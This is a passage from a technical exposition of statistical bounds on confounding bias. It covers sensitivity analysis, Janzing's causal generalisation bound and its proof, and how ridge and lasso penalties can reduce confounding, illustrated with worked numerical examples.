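### When the condition nearly holds

If E[h(Z)|x] varies only a little, the regression function is close to the causal one. A natural measure of the distortion is the share of the variance of h(Z) that X explains:

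η² = Var(E[h(Z)|X]) / Var h(Z)

Chernozhukov and colleagues call a ratio of this form the nonparametric R². The regression function's two losses differ by 2η²V. The share is 0 in the symmetric example, 25% in the linear-versus-quadratic example, 64% in the hotel example and 90% in the sign-reversal example.

Even when the share is small, the error in the effect of X can be large if V is large. Suppose the influence of Z on X in the sign-reversal example drops from 3 to 0.1, so that X = 0.1Z + N. X now explains only 1% of the hidden contribution, and the two losses of the regression function are nearly equal, at about 100 and 102. But the fitted slope is 0.01 and the causal slope is 1, so the bias cancels nearly all of the effect of X even though it is small compared with the total variation in the outcome.

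### Bounds from an assumed limit on the confounder

Sensitivity analysis starts from a limit on the strength of the hidden confounder and works out how large the bias could then be. Chernozhukov and colleagues derive such a bound for a wide range of causal quantities, with inputs that may be continuous. In the simplest version, the outcome is linear in the input and may depend on the other variables in any way. The bias of the input's coefficient is then at most

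|ρ| × √(R_Y² × R_X² / (1 − R_X²)) × S

Here R_X² is the share of the input's remaining variance that the hidden confounder explains after accounting for the recorded covariates. R_Y² is the corresponding share for the outcome, after accounting for the input as well. S is the square root of the ratio of the outcome's remaining variance to the input's, and the analyst can estimate it. The correlation ρ measures how strongly the errors in predicting the input are related to the errors in predicting the outcome when the confounder is missing. In the example with U and U², both shares are 100% but ρ is zero.

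The analyst cannot estimate ρ or the two shares from the data, and so has to assume limits for them. An analyst unwilling to restrict ρ or R_Y² can set both to 1 and limit only R_X².

In the sign-reversal example, Z explains 90% of the variance of X and 10/11 of the remaining variance of Y. S² is 11/10 and the correlation is perfect, so the bound is √(10/11 × 9 × 11/10) = 3, exactly the size of the bias. An analyst who assumed that a hidden cause explains at most half of each variance would get a bound of 0.74 and conclude that the causal slope lies between −2.74 and −1.26, when the true slope is 1. The error comes from the assumption, which nothing in the data contradicts. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest judging the assumed limits against how much the recorded covariates explain, which helps if the hidden cause resembles those covariates.

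Other methods limit different quantities. *Exploiting independence constraints for efficient estimation of bounds on causal effects* (Chang, Miles and colleagues, 2026) describes one approach that limits the confounder's effect on who gets the treatment. Another specifies how the outcomes of treated and untreated people with the same covariates would differ if both had the same treatment. Chernozhukov and colleagues object to the first approach when it limits the worst-case change in the odds of treatment, because a normally distributed confounder can make that change unbounded even if the confounding is slight. Their own bound depends only on averages. Chang and colleagues add a way to use known independences among the covariates to estimate the ends of the interval more precisely, though this does not change the width that comes from the confounding itself.

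### A bound without an assumed strength

Jung and Kang (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding*, derive a bound that requires no limit on the confounder's strength. They assume that the treatment is binary, that either treatment has a positive probability at every value of the recorded covariates, and that the same outcome values are possible with and without the intervention. The bound depends only on the propensity score e, the probability of the treatment in question given the covariates.

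This is because a share e of the cases gets the treatment without intervention, and the records show the distribution of their outcomes. Only the outcomes under treatment for the remaining share, 1 − e, are unknown. The probability of any event among the treated therefore differs from its probability under intervention by at most 1 − e. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is at most −log e. Jung and Kang turn such limits into intervals for the average outcome under the treatment.

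In the hotel example, the split alone gives only a wide range for the effect of price. Half of the nights have the high price, with an average occupancy of 80.5%. If occupancy on the other nights could have been anything from 0 to 100% at that price, average occupancy under do(X = high) lies between 40.25% and 90.25%. For the low price, the range is 27.25% to 77.25%. Raising the price could therefore change average occupancy by anything from −37 to +63 percentage points. This range includes the true value of −10, but the owner can't tell from it whether occupancy would rise or fall. The divergence limits follow from the split, so they cannot give narrower intervals for the same range of possible outcomes.

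Jung and Kang tested the method on data from a trial of home visits to infants, with treatment assignment altered to create confounding. They kept 5 of the 25 covariates and hid the rest, and their intervals contained the true average outcomes under treatment. These intervals narrow as e approaches 1, but fewer cases then remain untreated, so estimates of the average outcome without treatment and of the treatment effect become more uncertain.

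The method can't bound the average of an outcome that has no upper or lower limit, although the paper presents it as suitable for such outcomes. The unknown share of cases could have any average, and the paper's own formula gives an infinite interval. Estimates from a sample are finite because every sample has a largest outcome. The method can still bound the probability that the outcome stays below some threshold. Jung and Kang leave continuous treatments to future work. With a continuous treatment, any exact value has probability zero, so the limit −log e becomes infinite.

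### Inputs that create bias

Including every recorded variable to avoid missing a common cause can introduce a new bias. Evidence for Action's *Methods Notes* (2021) discuss a study of how housing subsidies affect children's cognition. Researchers might adjust for the family's income both at the start and at follow-up, but the subsidy itself can affect income at follow-up, and so can a hidden factor U that also affects cognition. If both raise income, then among families with the same later income, those with a subsidy will tend to have a lower U. Adjusting for later income thus introduces collider bias by linking the subsidy to U, even if the two were unrelated at the start.

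For example, suppose the subsidy X and the factor U are independent, later income is C = X + U + ν, and cognition is Y = U + ε, where X, U, ν and ε are again independent standard normal variables. The subsidy has no effect on cognition, and regressing Y on X alone correctly gives a slope of 0. Adding C to the regression changes the fit to 0.5C − 0.5X, which wrongly implies that the subsidy lowers cognition. The observational loss falls from 2 to 1.5, so a test on held-out data would favour the biased model.

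Pearl argues that the rule separating good controls from bad ones is hard to state without a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. With such a graph, the analyst can use the back-door test to check whether adjusting for a set of recorded variables is sufficient to remove confounding. The result depends on the arrows the analyst has drawn, including those from hidden variables.

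Adjusting for a covariate that the input does not affect can also increase the bias. The factor S in the bound of Chernozhukov and colleagues grows when recorded covariates explain more of the input, because less of the input's variation is then left for estimating the effect. In the sign-reversal example, suppose the analyst adds N, which influences X and is independent of Z, to the regression. The observational loss falls from 11 to 1, but the slope on X moves from −2 to −2.33, further from the true slope of 1. The analyst could instead use N as an instrumental variable. Because N affects Y only through X, dividing its covariance with Y by its covariance with X gives 1/1, the causal slope.

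## How a limited function class limits the error

If every function in a class is uncorrelated with the confounding contribution h(Z), the confounder cannot change which function a learner picks from that class. Correlations of exactly zero are rare, but small correlations are nearly as good. Janzing shows that small correlations are typical when many hidden causes influence the outcome with weights unrelated to their influence on the inputs. His causal generalisation bound limits the gap between interventional and observational loss for all functions in a class at once.

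### Two steps of generalisation

Statistical learning theory has long had such a bound for a different gap, the generalisation gap. An analyst picks the function with the lowest average loss on n recorded cases but wants a low expected loss on new cases from the same distribution. The generalisation gap is the difference between these two losses. *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) defines it using the expected loss itself, which the loss on a test set only estimates.

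For a single function chosen in advance, the gap is small when n is large. But the analyst chooses after seeing the data, and a rich class is likely to contain a function that happens to fit the noise. A useful bound therefore has to hold for all functions in the class F simultaneously:

expected loss ≤ average loss on the sample + C(F, n)

The capacity term C(F, n) grows with the richness of the class and falls with the number of cases. Janzing looks for an inequality of the same form for the step from observation to intervention:

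interventional loss ≤ observational loss + C(F)

Both losses here are expected values, so the new capacity term does not depend on n. When both inequalities hold, together they imply that the interventional loss is at most the loss on the sample plus the two capacity terms, and collecting more records shrinks only the first capacity term.

The second inequality can't follow from the data alone, as the two indistinguishable hotels show, so Janzing assumes a particular kind of confounder. He writes in his preprint's abstract that the guarantee is "only possible due to the underlying symmetries of the confounder model".

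### Many sources and a random direction

In the model, Z consists of ℓ hidden sources that are uncorrelated with each other and have variance 1. They may influence the inputs in any way, linear or not. Their direct contribution to the outcome is a weighted sum:

h(Z) = Zc = c₁Z₁ + … + c_ℓZ_ℓ

The squared weights add up to V, the variance of h(Z), so c is a vector of length √V in ℓ dimensions. The whole argument depends on the assumption that c is equally likely to point in any direction, however the sources affect the inputs and whatever the causal function g and the class F are.

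Suppose a thousand small features of soil and weather affect both a farm's yield and ten quantities that vary from field to field, such as water and seed density. The assumption is plausible if each feature's effect on yield is unrelated to its effects on those ten quantities.

By the loss-difference identity, the interventional loss of a function f exceeds its observational loss by twice the covariance of (f − g)(X) with Zc. If s_f is the vector of covariances of (f − g)(X) with each of the ℓ sources, this gap equals 2 s_f·c, which depends on the angle between s_f and c. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. With a thousand sources, the typical gap for a function chosen in advance is about 3% of what it would be if s_f and c were parallel.

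However, the learner chooses its function after seeing the data. It looks for a low observational loss, and it can lower that loss by choosing a function for which s_f points along c. How much it can lower the loss this way depends on how many different directions the class offers. Janzing measures this with the correlation dimension, d_corr, which is the dimension of the space spanned by the vectors Cov(f(X), Z) for all functions f in the class.

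The correlation dimension is at most the dimension of the class's span. It is therefore at most 10 for linear functions of ten inputs, and at most k for a network in which the analyst trains only a final layer on k fixed features. In the linear-versus-quadratic example, with Z and a rescaled Z² − 1 as sources, it is 1 for straight lines and 2 for quadratics. If the analyst trains all the weights of a large network, the span is usually so large that the only useful limit is ℓ, the number of sources.

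For linear functions, Janzing gives a second limit, the rank of the covariance matrix between inputs and sources. Suppose the thousand soil and weather features affect the farm's ten quantities only through one common factor, such as soil moisture. The covariance vectors of all linear functions then lie on a single line, so the correlation dimension is 1. Most of what the features add to the yield is uncorrelated with the inputs and acts as noise.

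### The proof

The vector s_f is the difference between Cov(f(X), Z) and Cov(g(X), Z). The first covariance lies in the space that defines the correlation dimension, d_corr. The second is the same for every f, so it adds at most one dimension. All the vectors s_f therefore lie in a subspace with at most d_corr + 1 dimensions, or at most d_corr if the class contains g.

If the standard deviation of (f − g)(X) is at most b for every f in the class, then no vector s_f is longer than b. Because the sources are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the squared length of s_f equals the variance of the best linear prediction of (f − g)(X) from Z, which can't exceed the variance of (f − g)(X) itself.

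Only the orthogonal projection of c onto the subspace, written c_F, contributes to the product s_f·c. The gap for any function in the class is therefore at most 2b times the length of c_F. This bound is uniform over the class because c_F is the same vector for every function.

We still have to show that c_F is usually short. Suppose the subspace has dimension k. We can rotate the axes so that the first k of them span the subspace. This does not change the distribution of c, since all directions are equally likely. The squared length of c_F is now the sum of the first k squared coordinates of c. All ℓ squared coordinates add up to V, and by symmetry each has the same average, V/ℓ. So the squared length of c_F averages Vk/ℓ.

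To limit the probability of a much larger value, Janzing uses a lemma from a proof of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss theorem on random projections. The idea is easiest to see when ℓ is large, as the first k coordinates then behave like independent normal variables with variance V/ℓ. For a sum S of k squared standard normal variables, Markov's inequality gives

P(S ≥ βk) ≤ e^(−tβk) (1 − 2t)^(−k/2)

for any t between 0 and 1/2. The best choice is t = (1 − 1/β)/2, which turns the right-hand side into exp(k(1 − β + ln β)/2). The lemma gives the same expression for a random direction in any number of dimensions.

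Together, these steps prove the theorem. For any β > 1, all functions f in the class satisfy

|interventional loss − observational loss| ≤ 2b √(Vβ(d_corr + 1)/ℓ)

except with a probability of at most exp((d_corr + 1)(1 − β + ln β)/2).

Janzing's own statement of the bound is missing a factor of 2 because his lemma is. It also bounds the interventional loss only from above, although the proof covers both directions. The n in his exponent is the dimension of the subspace, not the sample size. The conference version correctly gives the probability that the bound holds as one minus the exponential. The preprint omits the "1 −", which would mean that the bound almost always fails.

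The probability in the theorem is over the direction of c, not over repeated samples. A sample of n cases contains n random draws, but c is drawn only once per world, so all records from the same world share it. A failure probability of 1% means that the bound fails in at most 1% of the worlds that differ only in the direction of c.

### The bound in numbers

Suppose V = b = 1 and β = 3, with a thousand sources and a correlation dimension of 9. The bound is then 2√(3 × 10/1000), or about 0.35, and it fails with a probability of about 1%. Without any assumption about the direction of c, the gap could be as large as 2b√V = 2, which would require s_f and c to be parallel.

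For larger classes, a smaller β is enough to keep the failure probability near 1%, but the bound still rises:

| Correlation dimension | β | Bound on the gap | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0.35 | 1.1% |
| 99 | 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.9% |
| 499 | 1.2 | 1.55 | 1.2% |
| 899 | 1.15 | 2.03 | 1.0% |

In the last row, the bound is above 2 and therefore uninformative. It is also uninformative for a single source (ℓ = 1), whatever the function class, because the expression under the root is then at least Vβ, and β is greater than 1. In the sign-reversal example, which has one hidden cause, the largest possible gap for the fitted line is about 190 and the actual gap is 180.

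Janzing gives an example with many sources in which the confounding is still severe. Let the inputs be the sources themselves, X = Z, and let the outcome be X(a + c), where Xa is the causal part and Xc is the confounding part. Least squares over all linear functions then returns a + c instead of a. Having many sources doesn't reduce the error here because the correlation dimension of the class is as large as the number of sources. Regression over a class with a low correlation dimension would have treated nearly all of Xc as noise.

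### The cost of picking the wrong function

The bound also limits how much a learner loses by choosing on the wrong kind of data. Suppose the two losses differ by at most C for every function in the class. Let f̂ be the function with the lowest observational loss and f* the one with the lowest interventional loss. Then

interventional loss of f̂ ≤ observational loss of f̂ + C

≤ observational loss of f* + C

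≤ interventional loss of f* + 2C

The learner's choice is therefore at most 2C worse under intervention than the best function in the class, or at most 0.69 worse in the example with C = 0.35. The first and last lines use the bound in opposite directions, so a one-sided bound would not be enough.

For least squares, the same projection argument gives a much smaller figure, although Janzing's paper does not contain this result. If the class consists of all weighted sums of k features of the inputs, least squares with unlimited data returns the projection of the outcome onto the class, which is the projection of g plus the projection of h(Z). The projection of g is the best function in the class under intervention, so the excess interventional loss is the variance of the projection of h(Z).

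To find its average, choose the k features so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Each feature has a vector s of covariances with the sources, of length at most 1, and its coefficient in the projection of h(Z) is s·c. Over all directions of c, the square of this coefficient averages at most V/ℓ. Adding up the k features gives

average excess interventional loss ≤ Vk/ℓ

With V = 1, ten features and a thousand sources, this is 0.01, and the excess has only about a 1% chance of being above 0.03. The general bound gave 0.69 because it also covers functions far from g, whose two losses can differ by much more.

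The formula closely parallels one for overfitting. When an analyst fits k coefficients to n cases by least squares, noise with variance σ² raises the expected loss by about σ²k/n. In the confounding formula, the confounding contribution replaces the noise, and the number of hidden sources replaces the sample size.

### Limiting the length of the coefficients

An analyst can also limit a function class without reducing the number of inputs, by allowing only linear functions whose coefficient vector has length at most r. The correlation dimension does not depend on r, because short vectors span the same space as long ones, but another measure from learning theory does.

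The Rademacher complexity of a class measures how well its functions can fit pure noise. Each of n cases gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and each function in the class has an average product of its values with these signs. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of the largest absolute average in the class.

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, proved the standard bound in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. If all losses are at most B in absolute value, then with probability 1 − δ no function in the class has a generalisation gap above

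2R + B√(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

where R is the Rademacher complexity of the losses. They also checked bounds on the complexity of linear functions whose coefficient vectors have limited length. For centred inputs, the complexity is at most about r√(tr Σ_XX/n), where tr Σ_XX is the sum of the variances of all the inputs.

The same calculation works for confounding, though this too goes beyond Janzing's paper. For a linear function with coefficients w, the confounding term in the loss is twice the covariance of Xw with Zc. Among all w of length at most r, the largest such covariance is r times the length of Σ_XZ c, where Σ_XZ is the matrix of covariances between inputs and sources. Averaging the squared length over the directions of c gives (V/ℓ) tr(Σ_XZ Σ_ZX), which is at most V tr Σ_XX/ℓ. The largest covariance is therefore on average at most

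r√(V tr Σ_XX/ℓ)

The random weights in c replace the random signs, and ℓ again replaces n. The causal function g also adds a term to the gap, but this term is the same for every function in the class, so it does not affect the learner's choice.

The length-based bound can be informative even when the correlation dimension is too large for Janzing's bound to be. For example, with two thousand inputs whose variances add up to 10, a thousand sources and r = V = 1, the correlation dimension may be as high as 1,000, which makes Janzing's bound uninformative. The length-based limit on the confounding term is 2√(10/1000) = 0.2. If half of the total variance lies along a single direction and c is unfavourable, the term could reach 2√5, or about 4.5. Ridge regression keeps the fit within a class of this kind by penalising the squared length of the coefficient vector.

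### A small gap can accompany a bad fit

A class can have a small gap between its two losses and still contain no function that represents the true relation, so even unlimited data can't produce a good fit. Bandeira and colleagues call this model mismatch. For least squares with k features, the full excess loss over the causal function is the squared distance from g to the class plus the contribution of the confounder, which averages at most Vk/ℓ. Adding features reduces the distance but raises the limit on the confounder's average contribution.

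Suppose that Janzing's example X = Z has a thousand inputs, and that the causal vector a and the confounding vector c both have length 1. Least squares over all linear functions then has an excess of 1, all from confounding. Now suppose the analyst uses only ten inputs, chosen in advance. If those ten account for 90% of the squared length of a, the excess falls to 0.11, with 0.1 from the part of a they miss and 0.01 from confounding. But if a is spread evenly over all thousand inputs, the ten miss 99% of its squared length, and the excess is 0.99 + 0.01 = 1, the same as from using all the inputs or always predicting zero. A small class helps only if the analyst knows something about g that does not also hold for the confounding contribution.

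This knowledge has to come from outside the data. Suppose the analyst instead picks the ten inputs that correlate most strongly with the outcome. If a is zero, these are the ten inputs with the largest confounding weights, and together they carry about 8% of V instead of 1%. Janzing's theorem gives no useful limit here, because its class would have to include every linear function of any ten inputs, and these functions together span all thousand dimensions.

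The analyst can't calculate a numerical limit on the error from the theorem either. Janzing points out that ℓ, d_corr and b are all unobserved, and he values the result mostly for its qualitative insight. The analyst can replace d_corr with the number of features, but b depends on the unknown function g, and the records don't limit ℓ. The variance V is also unknown and can exceed the variance of the outcome. In the sign-reversal example, V is 100 and the variance of the outcome is 51, because the causal effect and the confounding partly cancel.

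### When the direction is not random

In their 2022 paper on interpolation, Vankadara and colleagues call Janzing's confounding model "highly constructed", but they still treat random directions as the most practically relevant case. They justify this by the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the mechanisms in a causal system share no information. If the mechanism by which the inputs affect the outcome contains no information about the confounding, the causal and confounding coefficient vectors will be nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. The fitted vector is their sum, so it still points partly along the causal vector. Without that principle, the fitted vector can be perpendicular to the causal vector or point away from it. In either case, always predicting zero has a lower interventional loss than any ridge fit in their model with uncorrelated inputs of equal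 variance.

The principle is least convincing when someone chooses the inputs with the outcome in mind, as in Facebook's ad targeting. Similarly, a farmer who gives poor soil more fertiliser is responding to hidden features because they lower the yield. Suppose there is one input, equal to h(Z)/√V plus independent noise of variance 1. Least squares then picks up half of V, however many sources there are. If the direction were random and there were a thousand sources, it would pick up at most a thousandth of V on average.

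A single dominant cause has a similar effect. When the direction is random, the chance that one of 1,000 sources supplies more than half of V is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. In the hotel example, the season supplies all of V. Adding 999 minor causes to the hotel's records of demand would raise ℓ to 1,000 but would barely change the bias of the fitted function.

The assumption that the sources are uncorrelated also matters. Janzing notes that a linear transformation can always make them uncorrelated, but the assumption of a random direction then applies to the transformed sources. Suppose the business cycle accounts for half of the variance of each of a thousand hidden prices, and the outcome responds to each price with an independent random coefficient that averages zero. The business cycle then accounts for half of the variance of h(Z) on average. After the transformation, the business cycle is roughly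 one source among a thousand, and a random direction would attribute only about a thousandth of the variance to it.

Work on a related problem gives some evidence for random disturbances of this general kind. In *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024) study populations that differ through many small random changes. Their model divides the possible cases into m groups of equal probability and multiplies the probability of each group by a random factor. The average of any quantity in the changed population then deviates from its original value much as it would in a random sample, with m in place of the sample size.

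The model also allows for populations whose random changes are correlated, which produces linear relations between their statistics. Jeong and Rothenhäusler looked for such relations in gene activity across 44 human tissues, using the covariances of 1,000 randomly chosen gene pairs. The covariances in one tissue predicted those in another with an R² of 0.71 for one pair of tissues and 0.02 for another pair. These data support the idea that differences between populations can behave like noise, but they do not show that hidden causes of inputs and outcome have unrelated weights, which Janzing's bound requires.

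Janzing calls his confounder model "hand-tuned" and says that it would not solve any of the hard problems of causal inference. He asks readers not to quote the preprint's broader claim, that standard penalties temper confounding in the same way as overfitting, without the strong assumptions behind it. He recommends discussing whether analysts who want causal models should restrict them more than they would for predictive accuracy, especially where they expect confounding to produce complex dependences. He thinks this could matter for deep learning as well, though the theorem is of little use for a network with all its weights free.

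### Bounds from other assumptions

A different bound does without random directions. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024), in *Generalization Bounds for Causal Regression*, consider a treatment that each case either gets or does not get, and a function that predicts the outcome under treatment. In the version without reweighting, and with the best choice of a free constant, their bound is

interventional loss ≤ loss among the treated + σ√Δ

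Here σ is the standard deviation of the loss under intervention. Δ measures how far treatment assignment departs from a randomised trial, where Δ is zero. It is the average of (p/p̄ − 1)², where p is a case's probability of treatment given all recorded and hidden causes, and p̄ is the overall share of treated cases.

For the hotel's high price, p is 0.9 in peak season and 0.1 off-peak, and p̄ is 0.5, so Δ is 0.64. The regression function has a loss of 0.018 on high-price nights, and σ is 0.081. The bound is 0.018 + 0.8 × 0.081 = 0.083, which equals the interventional loss. A single hidden cause produces all the confounding here, so Janzing's bound would be uninformative.

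The owner could not have done this calculation without a record of the seasons. Csillag and colleagues therefore replace Δ with an upper limit that the analyst can estimate from the data, and σ with half the largest possible loss. This makes the bound much weaker. If half the cases get the treatment, the limit on Δ is at least 2 whatever the recorded covariates are, so the bound adds at least 70% of the largest possible loss. For the hotel without any covariates, the limit on Δ is 4, and the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible squared error for an occupancy rate. Csillag and colleagues acknowledge that their limit stays above zero even in a randomised trial, but report that the bounds helped them choose between models in their experiments.

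Neither bound settles what happens when an intervention breaks the usual correlations among the inputs. In *Causal Forecasting*, Vankadara, Faller and colleagues (2021) study this problem for autoregressive models, which predict the next value of a time series from a weighted sum of past values. They assume there are no hidden confounders. The intervention sets one past value at random, independently of the others.

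If successive values are nearly equal, a model that relies on the last value and one that relies on the value before it make almost the same forecasts. Their forecasts diverge once someone sets one of the values separately. The bound for this case multiplies both the sample loss and a Rademacher term by 2κ, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the past values. For two past values with a correlation of 0.9, κ is 19 and the factor is 38. In simulations with 10,000 random processes per setting, the error of least squares under intervention was often several times its ordinary forecasting error. A small function class does not prevent these larger errors, because even a model with two coefficients can divide the effect wrongly between two inputs that almost always move together.

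## Why shrinking coefficients can reduce confounding bias

Analysts usually penalise large coefficients to prevent overfitting, and the penalty needed for this falls towards zero as the sample grows. Janzing argues that keeping a penalty can help even with unlimited data, because a hidden common cause can distort coefficients much as sampling noise does.

### One error term with two origins

Consider first a sample of n cases from the linear model Y = Xa + E, without any confounding. Let X̂ be the table of recorded inputs, with one row per case, and let Ê be the column of the n values of E, both centred. Least squares returns

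â = a + (X̂ᵀX̂)⁻¹ X̂ᵀÊ

The inputs and E are uncorrelated in the population, but in a finite sample they nearly always correlate by chance, so the second term is not zero. With a hidden common cause and unlimited data, the fitted coefficients are ã = a + Σ_XX⁻¹Σ_XE. The error has the same form, but it comes from a correlation in the population, so it does not shrink as n grows.

Janzing's Theorem 1 gives a model in which the two errors have the same distribution. As in his bound, E = Zc is a weighted sum of ℓ hidden sources. The inputs are weighted sums of the same sources, X = ZM, and each row of M lists one source's influence on the inputs. The covariances are then Σ_XX = MᵀM and Σ_XE = Mᵀc. These are the finite-sample expressions with M in place of X̂ and c in place of Ê, so each hidden source corresponds to one recorded case. If the influences of the ℓ sources have the same distribution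 as the inputs and noise of n = ℓ cases, then the covariances have the same distribution as in the finite-sample case, and so does the error.

The sign-reversal example illustrates the correspondence. Its sources Z, N and ε influence X with weights 3, 1 and 0, and E with weights −10, 0 and 1. If we treat each source as a record and set the causal slope to 1, the points (x, y) are (3, −7), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The least-squares line through the origin has slope (−21 + 1 + 0)/(9 + 1 + 0) = −2, which equals the confounded slope. Most analysts would distrust a line fitted to three points, one of them far from the rest, and the slope fitted to unlimited records of X and Y deserves no more trust here.

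Ridge regression and the lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, use the data only through the covariances. In Janzing's model, they therefore recover the causal coefficients a as well, on average, from confounded data as from ℓ unconfounded cases. This requires M and c to be unrelated, as inputs and noise are in an unconfounded sample.

### The penalty as a belief about confounding

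Ridge regression also has a Bayesian justification. Suppose that before seeing the data, the analyst regards each causal coefficient as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², and the noise as normal with variance σ². The most probable coefficients given the data are then the ridge estimate with penalty σ²/(nτ²), when the squared error is averaged over the n cases. As n grows, the data outweigh the prior and the penalty approaches zero.

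With unlimited confounded data, the analyst knows ã exactly. What remains unknown is how ã splits into the causal part a and the bias Γ. Janzing's Theorem 2 therefore adds a second prior, for the part of E that the inputs can predict. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, this prior amounts to treating each entry of Γ as normal with mean 0 and some variance σ_Γ². The most probable a is then the ridge estimate with penalty

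λ = σ_Γ²/τ²

The penalty is the ratio of the confounding to the causal effects that the analyst expects, and collecting more data does not reduce it. The lasso follows in the same way from a prior under which most causal coefficients are close to zero and a few are large. The data cannot show whether the prior behind either estimate is right, so an analyst who expects too little confounding will get coefficients that are too large and have no way to detect the error from the data.

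### The best penalty in the simplest case

We can also find the best penalty without any prior, if we know a. Let the inputs again be uncorrelated with variance 1, and the data unlimited. The observational loss of a coefficient vector w exceeds its minimum by ‖w − ã‖², so ridge regression minimises

‖w − ã‖² + λ‖w‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = ã/(1 + λ), so the penalty multiplies every fitted coefficient by the same number, t = 1/(1 + λ).

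Under intervention, the loss of tã exceeds that of the causal function by

‖tã − a‖² = t²‖ã‖² − 2t⟨a, ã⟩ + ‖a‖²

where ⟨a, ã⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. This is smallest at t = ⟨a, ã⟩/‖ã‖². Vankadara and colleagues define the confounding strength as the share of the fitted signal that is due to confounding:

ζ = ⟨Γ, ã⟩/‖ã‖²

Since a = ã − Γ, the best multiplier is 1 − ζ. Setting 1/(1 + λ) equal to 1 − ζ gives the best penalty, λ = ζ/(1 − ζ).

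With a single input, ζ is simply 1 − a/ã, and its ranges have a plain meaning:

| Confounding strength | What the confounder does to a single coefficient | Best multiplier | Best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Hides part of the effect | Above 1 | Negative |
| 0 | Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exaggerates the effect | Between 0 and 1 | ζ/(1 − ζ) |
| 1 | Creates an apparent effect where there is none | 0 | Infinite |
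| Above 1 | Reverses the sign | Negative | Infinite |

In the last row, ridge regression can't reach the best multiplier because a positive penalty can shrink a coefficient toward zero but can't change its sign.

The sign-reversal example belongs there. With a = 1, ã = −2 and Γ = −3, the confounding strength is (−3)(−2)/4 = 1.5. The best multiplier is −0.5, which would turn −2 into the true slope of 1. As the penalty grows, the interventional loss falls from 191 towards 111, the loss from always predicting zero, so predicting zero beats every positive multiple of the fit. (The input has variance 10 instead of 1, but with a single input this only rescales λ.)

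The benefit of a penalty is easiest to see when a and Γ are perpendicular. The full fit then has an excess loss of ζ‖ã‖² under intervention, predicting zero has (1 − ζ)‖ã‖², and the best ridge fit has ζ(1 − ζ)‖ã‖². The best ridge penalty therefore removes a fraction ζ of the full fit's excess loss, which is half at ζ = 0.5 but only a fifth at ζ = 0.2. Ridge regression shortens the fitted vector here without changing its direction, so any error caused by a wrong direction remains.

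The lasso does change the direction of the coefficient vector. Suppose there are 100 such inputs, only one of which affects the outcome, with a coefficient of 1, and confounding shifts each fitted coefficient by 0.1 up or down. The excess loss is 1, and the best ridge penalty removes about half of it. A lasso penalty of 0.2 moves every coefficient 0.1 towards zero. This sets the 99 spurious coefficients to zero and leaves the real one at 1 or 0.8, so the excess loss is at most 0.04. The lasso does better only because we assumed that real effects are few and large, while the confounding is small and spread across the inputs.

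### Confounding and overfitting together

Real data are both confounded and limited. Vankadara and colleagues study both problems at once in their linear model, again with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. They let the number of inputs d and the number of cases n grow so that d/n approaches a constant γ. If γ is above 1, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly. In that case they consider the shortest one, the minimum-norm interpolator, which is also the limit of ridge regression as the penalty goes to zero.

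The excess loss under intervention is the sum of a bias and a variance. The bias is the squared distance from a to the average fitted vector, where the average runs over repeated draws of the outcomes. The variance measures how much the fitted vector moves around that average, and it is the same whether the analyst wants to predict or to intervene, because the fit is the same. Without a penalty, the paper's formulas reduce to

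‖Γ‖² + σ̃²γ/(1 − γ) for γ below 1

‖Γ‖²/γ + ‖a‖²(1 − 1/γ) + σ̃²/(γ − 1) for γ above 1

where σ̃² is the variance of the outcome around the regression function. The last term in each line is the variance.

The table applies these formulas to three systems with the same observational distribution, in which ‖ã‖² = 5 and σ̃² = 1. In the two confounded systems, a and Γ are perpendicular.

| Inputs per case (γ) | ζ = 0 | ζ = 0.2 | ζ = 0.8 |
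|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 4.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | 10.00 | 13.00 |
| 1.1 | 10.45 | 11.27 | 13.73 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 4.61 | 3.81 | 1.41 |
| Always predicting zero | 5 | 4 | 1 |

In every column the excess loss rises without limit as γ approaches 1 and then comes down again. Machine-learning researchers know this pattern from ordinary prediction as double descent, and the variance causes it in both settings. (The columns agree at γ = 2 because the bias there is half of ‖a‖² + ‖Γ‖², which is 5 in all three systems.)

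In the last column, the bias falls as γ increases beyond 1, unlike anything in ordinary prediction. It falls because a fit with many inputs and few cases picks up little overall, and so a smaller share of the confounding. This happens only if Γ is longer than a, and then the interpolator never does better than predicting zero, so the lower bias is no reason to interpolate confounded data.

A ridge penalty removes the peak at γ = 1. For prediction it always trades more bias for less variance, whereas under intervention it can reduce both. The paper's formulas show this once we write the excess loss under intervention as

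excess loss in prediction + ‖Γ‖² − 2ζ‖ã‖² s(λ)

Here s(λ) is the share of ã that the fit loses on average. It grows with the penalty, and with unlimited data it equals λ/(1 + λ). At the penalty that is best for prediction, a slight increase in λ has almost no effect on the first term, but it lowers the last term if ζ is positive. The best penalty for intervention is therefore larger than the best one for prediction when ζ > 0, equal when ζ = 0, and smaller when ζ < 0 (Theorem 5.1 of Vankadara and colleagues). In their preprint, they present the theorem as settling Janzing's conjecture that causal models generally need more regularisation than predictive ones. The theorem confirms the conjecture for positive ζ but refutes it for negative ζ.

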